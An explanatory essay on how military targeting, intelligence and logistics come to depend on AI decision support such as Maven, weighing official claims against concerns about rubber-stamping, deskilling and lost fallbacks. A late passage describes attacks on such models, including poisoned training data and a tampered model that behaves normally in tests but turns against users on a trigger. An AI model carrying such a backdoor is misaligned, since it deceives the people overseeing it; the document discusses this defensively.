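# How to tell when military decisions have come to depend on AI

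## How AI enters military decisions and what it means to depend on it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and plan supplies. Typically the software is an AI decision support system, which sorts data, flags objects or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), dates this kind of computer support to the 1970s. Older programs followed fixed rules, so the same input always gave the same output. One example, from *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

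Official policy keeps the decision with people, but even under that policy a staff can lose the ability to work without the software, or the people who approve its output can stop catching its mistakes. Telling whether either has happened requires knowing which steps of the work use the software. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, with some from Israel and Ukraine.

### From sensor to strike

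A decision chain is the sequence of steps from collecting data to acting on it, with the people and systems that handle each step. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for a target that turns up unexpectedly: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher.

Finding a truck in drone footage used to be the job of an analyst watching a screen, and there were never enough analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the Pentagon's main AI platform by the Washington think tank CSIS. Now a computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, goes through the video and puts a yellow box around each possible target.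 This is where AI first influences the decision, because the boxes steer people's attention and they can easily overlook a truck without one.

In the fix step, staff establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. They point more sensors at it and compare the sighting with radar, intercepted signals, documents and earlier images. Here too, software does much of the combining, which is called fusion. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. In the track step, staff keep the truck in view. If the sensors lose it, staff may have to go back to fixing it, or even to finding it.

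Most of the checks happen in the step the doctrine calls "target", which can also take the longest. Someone nominates the truck as a target. Staff check it against the no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals and churches, a list of restricted targets, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their surroundings, and match a weapon to the target. Military lawyers advise the commander, who makes the decision. AI can be used at several of these points. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) lists identifying people and objects, choosing weapons and estimating collateral damage as common uses. In Maven, an algorithm also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike.

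An authorized officer then approves the strike, the order goes to the crew, and sensors record the result so that staff can judge whether to strike again. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a single user works in one interface to pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. A mistake made in the first step can still go unnoticed in the last. For example, footage of a burning truck confirms that the truck was hit, but not that it ever carried a launcher.

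The approving officer usually sees the truck as an entry in an electronic target folder, which holds target data, a proposed weapon, a collateral damage estimate and precise aim points. Each of these results from an earlier judgment by a person or a program. Intelligence agencies vet the folder, and its collateral damage section must first be at least "minimally populated", according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. But a completed field is little evidence that the estimate is good. The original video may be a click away, but the officer needs time and a reason to doubt the summary before opening it.

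Officers relied on other people's summaries long before AI. The commander of a targeting centre far from the fighting in the 2011 air campaign over Libya said it developed about three quarters of the Air Force's targets and a similar share of the collateral damage estimates. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work. An officer in 2011 could call the analyst and ask why a building was on the list, but a model that has learned from data may not provide a comparable explanation. *Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that such tools could help commanders spare civilians and advises checking their output against several sources. This is hard on a display that combines data from several sources, because two entries that look independent may have come through the same software.

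Intelligence reporting follows a similar chain, but without a strike at the end. The company Primer markets a system that isolates Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and reduces it to bullet points. An analyst writes a report from the bullet points and a commander reads the report, two steps removed from what the soldier said on the radio. Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained system could flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

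A supply plan starts from stock records and reports of what units have used. Software can forecast needs and propose deliveries, which a logistics officer approves before the convoys leave. A bad forecast harms nobody that day, but it may leave a brigade short of shells a month later and so limit what its commander can order. Nadibaidze and colleagues call the way such tools end up shaping the use of force a "cascading effect". The Pentagon is less advanced in logistics than in targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, conceded in September 2026 that the Pentagon was not yet good at integrating its supply-chain data, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

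### What Maven is

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. It produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform supplied by the data-analysis company Palantir. Google worked on the early image recognition but chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. In those years, units usually saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. A unit that lost the detections would still have had its old viewer. Palantir's prototype for a dedicated display then grew into the present platform, which includes both the viewer and the detections.

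The platform has three main technical parts. The first, image recognition, uses models to find and label objects in satellite pictures and drone video. The second, data integration, brings feeds in incompatible formats onto one map, where users can also hand tasks to each other. The US Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) describes a "single pane of glass" on top of a data management platform. Much of the data integration is ordinary software, and it may be the part staff would miss most. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

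Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the third and newest part. They run through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask them questions in plain English, have them work through documents, and request possible courses of action. A former technology chief of the programme said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude did this work until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal.

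A unit's dependence on Maven is better assessed separately for each part of the system. A staff that lost the language model would still have the map and the yellow boxes, but if it lost the data layer, the other two parts would have little data to process and nowhere to display their results.

Even so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Israel's Harpy, which loiters in the air and homes in on radars, is a long-standing example of such a weapon. Wood and colleagues sort systems by whether they advise on a decision, recommend one or execute one. A program that summarises radio traffic advises, and the Harpy executes. Israel's Lavender, which scores people by their inferred likelihood of being a threat, recommends, though what outsiders know of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence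 personnel.

Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person stands between the recommendation and the strike. How much this difference matters depends on what the person does. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human "in the loop" guarantees no particular quality of involvement, and they raise the possibility that officers become rubber stamps. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, go further and argue that the way these systems work challenges a person's ability to exercise judgment at all.

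### Two questions about dependence

A system is load-bearing, like a wall that holds up a building, if removing it would stop a decision chain or markedly change its results. Decisions can also come to depend on a system because nobody corrects it any more. The removal test doesn't cover this, so a separate check is needed of whether human review still changes wrong results.

"Markedly" needs a standard of comparison. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system. A staff that fell back to a tenth of that pace would still produce targets. Whether its chain had failed would depend on whether the war plan assumed the faster pace and whether the slower method would have chosen different targets.

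The second question is whether oversight is effective, meaning that the people who review results have the information, time, skill and authority to change a wrong one, and do change it. The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | Review still changes wrong results | Review no longer changes wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| The chain works without the system | Linguists use machine translation to save time, check it against the recordings, and could translate the day's intercepts themselves. | Logistics staff accept a supply forecast unread, although last year's spreadsheet would still give them a usable plan. |
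| The chain fails or changes markedly without it | Nobody could search the day's satellite images by eye, but analysts open the image behind each flagged object and throw out the wrong ones. | A small targeting cell receives more nominations than it can examine, has nobody left who can build a target folder by hand, and approves by default. |

A force can depend heavily on a tool and still oversee it well, and with satellite images it may have no alternative to depending on one. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. No army can fall back on reviewing that many by hand. Its analysts can check what the software flags, but that check doesn't cover what the software missed.

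The supply forecast is the opposite case. Switching it off would do no damage, and leaving it on might, because nobody reads it.

Each question also needs its own evidence. A withdrawal test, in which a unit has to do its work without the system, helps answer the first. For the second, an examiner can mix planted test cases (recommendations known to be wrong) with the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. The approval rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, is easier to collect but much harder to interpret. If reviewers approve 95 out of 100 recommendations, they may have caught all five that were wrong, or they may have caught only five of 20, an error-catch rate of one in four.

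Staff numbers can also be misleading. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is strong evidence that Maven is useful, but it is evidence that the Army depends on Maven only if the Army no longer has the other 2,000 people to call on. The comparison also doesn't measure how many wrong targets the 20 would catch.

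### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a bad output. For example, the software labels a farm truck as a launcher, and the reviewer approves the target even though the video plainly shows hay in the back. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the software flagged nothing, even though a launcher is visible on the screen. Errors of omission are harder to count because there is no recommendation on file to check.

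Presentation can make this worse. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which the way an option appears on screen inclines people to accept it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can produce wrong information in a confident tone, along with made-up justifications for it. It also warns that whole organisations may rely too much on a tool because it seems easy to use.

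People also sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A count of rejections is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, because a reviewer who rejected a tenth of recommendations at random would look careful by that measure.

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. Analysts who can no longer tell a launcher from a farm truck by eye cannot do the software's job or correct its mistakes. A unit can lose a skill even if no one forgets it, because soldiers move on and their replacements learn only the current system.

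Some signs of dependence appear before anything goes wrong, such as a falling catch rate on planted test cases or a unit that has stopped rehearsing without the system. Other evidence appears only after harm has happened. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) looked back at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, and either way the finding came too late to protect the people in those strikes.

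### Why nobody has to decide

Depending on a piece of software can be a deliberate choice. The US military, for example, requires its staffs to use one particular program to estimate the collateral damage of conventional weapons. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a program of record, which has its own approved place in the long-term budget, and wrote of making AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's strategy for command and control. But Maven was already in wide use by then, and the Marine Corps had called it a program of record in September 2025. Deciding to adopt a system is also different from deciding to do without the alternatives, which tends to happen piecemeal.

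Retiring older software is one way the military comes to depend on AI. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The change made sense because people had been moving detections from one system to the next by hand. But the retired systems were also the obvious backups, and Air Force doctrine tells commanders to make sure that planners have backup systems.

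Individual units also change their habits. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps left its units to work Maven into their own decision-making and adjust their procedures as they went, and that every command in the service had access by October 2026. The official running the US Army's training plan said that Maven was "being fielded so fast" that instruction had to hurry to keep up. New uses arrive one at a time. The platform began in intelligence analysis and has spread to targeting, logistics and disaster relief, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's podcast. Each step can be sensible on its own, and nobody may ask whether the staff could still do the whole job unaided.

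Commanders may not notice how much they rely on AI. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a second-hand news summary, quotes Joe O'Callaghan, who directs AI work at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, as saying, "Every commander is using the AI, bottom line." He added that some of them deny it until he asks what is on their screens. O'Callaghan helped to design Maven, so he has reason to stress how widely it is used. Still, a commander who does not know that a picture came from a model has no particular reason to check it, or to ask what the staff would do without the model.

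## The case that commanders still decide and AI only speeds the work

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, released a video about the campaign. He said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot," what not to shoot and when. AI tools sifted the data and could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

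In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, also distinguishes "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Deptula thinks AI support is acceptable as long as commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

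Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, makes a stronger claim. In a talk about bringing AI into all the department's decision-making, he said that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," according to Defense One. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. He said the newer tools "amplify human judgment".

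Palantir's position is close to Cooper's. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's business in the UK and Europe, called Maven a "support tool" in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted. He said a human always makes the ultimate decision, and added, "That's the current set-up." When the BBC asked about commanders who are short of time and order their officers to rubber-stamp the output, Mosley replied that this was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide who makes which decision.

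Cooper was running the war, Stanley's office oversees Maven, and Palantir sells it, so all three have reasons to defend the system. Their argument still deserves to be judged on its merits, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

### The argument in steps

A commander who approves a strike is responsible for it, whether a person or software recommended it. Officers are already responsible for strikes based on the work of analysts they have never met, and using software doesn't change that. People who are wary of these systems also accept this. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that commanders and analysts must answer for errors that harm civilians even if nobody explicitly decided on the strike.

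This principle settles who is to blame after a bad strike. It doesn't show that anyone looked at the evidence beforehand, because an officer who approves a target folder unread is just as responsible as one who reads it. Blame may also be less settled in practice. The Pentagon declined to comment when the BBC asked who would be held responsible if something went wrong with systems like Maven.

Military staffs make mistakes without AI too. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), cites NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an American aircraft's strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It is therefore fair to compare a staff that uses AI with the same people doing the same work without it, rather than with a staff that never errs.

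Supporters of AI can point to the school strike in Minab, where an American missile killed 168 people, by the Iranian government's count, on the first day of the Iran war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts. The analysts had missed public information about the school and overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures. Software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel might have caught the change, but by common practice reviewers would have sent the target for that comparison only if they had already noticed something odd.

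Minab, however, is a poor example of an error made without AI. RUSI also blames faulty historical data and careless intelligence work, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped with tracking, modelling or choosing the weapon. Supporting the argument would require comparing the error rates of staffs with and without AI on similar targets. Stanley told Congress that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but he gave no error rate for either.

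Supporters also expect faster sorting to free time for judgment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners could use the saved hours either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. That choice is the Pentagon's, and one sign of how it has chosen is discouraging. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. This was the month before his deputy ordered Maven made a program of record. The cuts removed people whose job was to think about civilian harm, though they don't show how long officers spent on each target.

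Armed forces have also relied on radar and satellite navigation for decades without handing over command. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems from the 1980s, went further than Maven does, because they could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switched that mode on. The crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, did shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but these precedents still show that a force can depend completely on a device and remain in command of it.

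Satellite navigation is a weaker guide to software that labels and ranks targets. A satellite receiver gives a truck's position, which a navigator can check against a map. Maven may also label the truck a missile launcher and suggest which aircraft should hit it, and a wrong label is harder to notice than a wrong position.

Refusing good advice also kills people. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. A launcher that appears in footage nobody watches can still fire. An officer who distrusts all machine output would also miss good advice to hold back, such as a warning that a building on an old target list is now a school. So a fair assessment has to count the right recommendations that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

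These steps make a reasonable case that AI *can* leave commanders in charge, but not that it "only" speeds the work. If the software spots launchers that tired analysts would have missed, it changes which targets reach the commander, and Stanley counts this as a benefit. The claim to test is that commanders still judge what the software shows them.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's value comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

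In these exercises, troops look for possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They start with simple simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps matched the celebrated 2003 targeting cell's performance in these exercises. According to Probasco, the corps's cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

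The two numbers may not count the same thing. The 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 may include people elsewhere who supported one. If so, a fair comparison would also count the corps's outside help. At least 21 software and AI companies helped build Maven, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises.

Probasco doesn't say what "performance" means. It could be the number of targets, the time per target, the accuracy or some mixture. She left out details of the system because it is in operational use. She gives no count of wrong targets for either cell and no estimate of civilian harm.

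The two cells also worked under different conditions. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the Iraq war, describes what appears to be the same 2003 cell. It worked from an air base on the Arabian Peninsula and covered an area of roughly 500 by 700 miles in a real war. Its staff already had the help of the latest computer technology of the day. Satellites, networks and ordinary software improved over the two decades between the cells, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of those improvements from that of AI. A better test would have put the same corps through the same exercise with and without Maven.

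Later accounts have made the result sound firmer than it was. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000, but CSIS ties the assessment to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison from Probasco's study, and Palantir made it in very similar words, quoted in The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges*. These accounts repeat one finding and add no new measurements. The corps' own deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, at one point gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

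I think a less famous detail in Probasco's study is better evidence that people stayed in charge.

Operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. In another case, soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm less reliable and worked with the developers to improve it. Staff who notice such problems are checking the algorithm's output against something else. These accounts come from interviews, though, and there is no record of how often soldiers missed such problems.

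The result also does not show that saving labour gives people more time to think. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Planning and supply

*Beyond Targeting*, which CSET published in July 2026, extends the case to staff work that gets less attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use the examples of planning air missions and supplying artillery with ammunition.

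The US military plans most air strikes on a 72-hour cycle. Planners agree on a list of targets, match weapons to them, allocate aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and write the orders. Much of the target list is kept in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. If one planner moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still working from last night's file, aircraft could bomb a protected site because of a clerical error. A single shared database would reduce that risk, and most of the work involved is ordinary data management.

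The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target after that can mean taking an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a replacement, and so on through the plan. Parcel companies solve similar problems with scheduling software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that such software, with human review, could cut the allocation step from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours. They would leave the choice of weapons to experienced people because they doubt AI can do it reliably.

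Guns that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner, and units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets. If it also held data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft resupply order up to date for an officer to review and send.

The main obstacle in both examples is missing data. Software might find two available F-35s and two pilots for a mission but have no access to records showing whether the pilots are qualified to fire the missile, because their squadron keeps that information in its own files. Today a planner has to ask the squadron. Without that information, an automated plan could look complete but be impossible to fly.

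These proposals are for systems that do not yet exist, and the 12-to-18-hour figure rests on an Air Force study from 2005. They make it plausible that AI could reduce human error in dull, complicated work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect lower staffing as a benefit, but warn that leaders may cut the people and time that difficult judgments need, leaving a force less able to cope when the software fails.

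### What would count against this view

The claim that commanders still decide is open to testing. Any of these findings would weaken it:

- Reviewers who use AI catch fewer planted errors than a staff that works through the same material without it.
- Two staffs start from the same raw data, one with AI and one without, and their commanders approve markedly different targets. The commander with AI cannot explain the difference from the evidence.
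- Review time per target falls as the number of targets rises, and the saved hours go into more strikes.
- Commanders almost never change or reject a recommendation, although tests show that wrong ones still reach them.
- After a mistaken strike, investigators cannot find anyone who weighed the evidence for the target.

Another warning sign would be a human step that leaves no room for judgment. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said a human stays in the loop but militaries can choose how far to automate targeting, within the law. The pilot in this example makes the final decision, but may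 have no way to check whether the software has identified the target correctly.

Several of these tests require a record of which strikes used AI, and the US military may not keep one. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such a record, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without AI.

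## The case that approval is becoming a formality and the fallback is disappearing

Most critics of military AI accept that a person still approves each strike, as Admiral Cooper said, but they have two concerns. One is rubber-stamping, where the person no longer judges the strike before approving it. The other is the loss of a fallback. Officers who judge well with the software may still be unable to work without it if it fails, the supplier withdraws it or an enemy corrupts it. The same people often hold both concerns, but a remedy for one may not address the other.

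### Signing without judging

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has to weigh these without a common unit, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision support may reduce this judgment to a calculation.

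Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, starts with a practice older than today's AI. The United States and some of its allies have set a cutoff for expected civilian deaths, below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. Suppose the cutoff is five and the software estimates that a strike on a truck would kill four civilians. The cutoff determines who may approve the strike, but a hurried officer can easily take it to mean that four deaths are acceptable. Those deaths may not be acceptable if the truck will be on an empty road an hour later.

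The estimate can also act as an anchor, a first number that pulls later judgments towards it. If a new report says a family is in the building, the officer may raise the estimate from four to six instead of working it out again from scratch. Dorsey's paper is a legal argument and doesn't measure how far a software estimate shifts commanders' judgments.

Nadibaidze and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the human's part of such a decision from the machine's. They call the arrangement "distributed agency". Developers choose what data the software uses, the software selects a few options, and the officer picks one. An officer who wants something that isn't on the screen has to think of it unprompted and find time to work it out.

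*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an imagined case in which a target is about to move. The software revises the strike options to use only aircraft already in the area, and shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. They still use their judgment, but the software has already chosen the options and estimated the harm.

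*How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the European think tank cep, uses two conditions from philosophy to define sufficient human control over an AI system. First, the system's behaviour must reflect the reasons and values of the people it serves. Second, some identifiable person must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for using it. An officer could sign every strike order even if the system met neither condition.

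Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses raised this concern in Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The session was apparently the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, listed five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

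Human Rights Watch, one of those organisations, had set out its concern in June. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for talks at the United Nations, noted that armed forces were bringing AI into decisions about which targets to attack, what force to use and how much civilian harm was likely. Dorsey is worried about the last of these judgments.

The commission's witness list had nobody from the Pentagon or from a company that sells these systems, the people best placed to say how often officers reject a recommendation. The hearing is therefore better evidence that the concern has spread than that it is correct. The concern has also spread beyond human rights groups. When three House members introduced a bipartisan bill on autonomous weapons in July, Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) welcomed the question but warned that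 the answer could not be reduced to "who clicks last".

### Why accepting is the easy choice

Even a diligent, careful officer can start approving recommendations without scrutiny, because four ordinary pressures make them easier to accept than to question.

The first is volume. In an invented targeting cell, one officer reviews 30 nominations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 16 minutes for each. New software then produces 240 nominations per shift, and the time for each falls to two minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check only 48 of them, and the other 192 have to wait or go through on trust. Dorsey warns that target lists can grow so long that staff altogether skip the steps that verify targets.

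Pressure to act quickly adds to this, because a target may move and superiors may want more strikes. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that a senior American targeting expert told Bloomberg that Maven let him sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The figures come from one person, date from 2024 or earlier, and don't show how much checking others had done before the targets reached him.

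An officer who does question a recommendation needs something to check it against. If the screen shows a truck labelled "launcher" with 87 percent confidence, the officer can't tell from the number which feature of the truck produced the label, and has to go back to the video. A language model's explanation may not help, as Küsters and Conradie point out, because it is just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

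The last pressure is that rejecting a recommendation can be riskier for the officer than approving it. An officer who rejects a strike on a real launcher may have to explain why it was still there to fire at a base, while one who approves a strike on a farm truck may never hear about the mistake. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and one mistaken strike in ten comes to light. An officer who approved everything unread would then get into trouble once in 200 approvals, while checking would take time on every one.

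Küsters and Conradie similarly argue that if superiors reward the number of targets and seldom punish errors, reviewers have a reason not to check carefully. They add that some people may welcome AI because they can blame it for a bad result. This is plausible, but they give no figures on how often it happens. Their account of the Minab school strike is weaker. They write that Claude almost certainly picked the target, but Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts.

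The pressures reinforce each other. A long queue leaves less time to reopen the video, and an officer who has found nothing wrong in 50 checks has less reason to make the next one. When officers approve recommendations without reading them, the approval rate rises. A manager may take that as proof that the software is accurate and use it to justify a longer queue.

If this account is right, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as the queue grows, even if the software and the reviewers stay the same. That share should recover when they get more time, better access to the evidence or credit for finding mistakes. Küsters and Conradie think such remedies can work, and suggest training reviewers against automation bias, showing them how the system reached its result, and making everyone wait a minimum time before acting on a recommendation.

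### What defenders say about judgment

The best reply starts by giving up the slogan "human in the loop". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", but doesn't conclude that people should control every step. When an F/A-18 takes off from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop and watch closely, though they remain responsible for the aircraft.

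By this reasoning, a quick approval can be sensible if the software has proved reliable. Kahn also thinks armed forces may be better than companies at managing automation bias, since they can test equipment at length, train every user and order them to follow procedures.

The catapult is a favourable example, though, because a launch has one correct result and everyone on deck knows within seconds whether it went well. A targeting cell may never learn that a truck it destroyed was carrying hay, and without that feedback it is hard to know whether to trust the software. Kahn's point about training and testing is stronger, but it is about what armed forces can do, and critics are asking whether they do it.

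Some officers resist the pressure to accept. An American targeting official told Bloomberg that he would not fully trust Maven, even though trusting it would be faster, because "that would introduce errors". Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite the argument that people may trust AI less as they learn more about its mistakes. So rubber-stamping isn't inevitable, and it may be common in one headquarters and rare in another.

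### Losing the fallback

The second concern, that the fallback is disappearing, has been voiced inside the Pentagon. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to the AI.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later recalled on a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if, in the next such fight, "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and American troops were left at risk. He raised the concern with Defense Secretary Hegseth. Michael said it was a "whoa moment" for the leadership to find the Pentagon potentially "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative," according to Fortune (2026). Claude was then the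 only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

Michael was in a public fight with Anthropic when he told this story, so he had a reason to stress the danger of relying on the company. But he was also admitting that the Pentagon had let itself depend on one supplier, which is unflattering for an official to say. His account is good evidence that leaders feared losing the model, but it would take a withdrawal test to show how much work would have stopped without it.

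A refusal or a crash is at least easy to notice. The screen goes blank or the model declines, and the staff know they need another way to work. Corruption is harder to deal with because the software keeps running. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three ways an enemy could cause it:

- Poisoned training data could teach a model to make certain mistakes before anyone installs it.
- Fake sensor signals could mislead a sound model during an operation.
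- A tampered model could behave normally in tests and turn against its users when a particular trigger appears.

Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that military systems could plausibly suffer them too. Old data can do similar damage without any enemy action. In all these cases, a backup helps only if someone realises it is time to use it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect repeated deference to recommendations to cause deskilling, which makes people less likely to realise this.

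Waiting makes the fallback harder to restore. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that weapons programmes gain supporters once they are funded, that units come to depend on the systems they have, and that doctrine changes to suit the available tools. An army that tried to restore its old targeting cells ten years from now might struggle to find instructors.

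### When every unit makes the same mistake

Replacing many analysts with one model can also lead different headquarters to make the same mistakes, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose two headquarters each misidentify one vehicle in 20. If their errors are independent, they will both get the same vehicle wrong once in 400. If both copy the label from the same model without checking it, they will both be wrong once in 20, and the second headquarters will catch none of the first's mistakes.

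This is correlated error. If each headquarters is wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about a given vehicle is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 5 percent and r at 0.5, both are wrong about one vehicle in 38, compared with one in 400 if their errors were independent. Partly shared errors can therefore remove much of the benefit of a second opinion.

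The danger grows with the number of units using the same model. Ten units might all mistake the same kind of water tanker for a launcher and strike it wherever it appears, whereas ten separate groups of analysts might each make a few scattered mistakes. If the units compared results, they would find that they agreed and might take that as confirmation.

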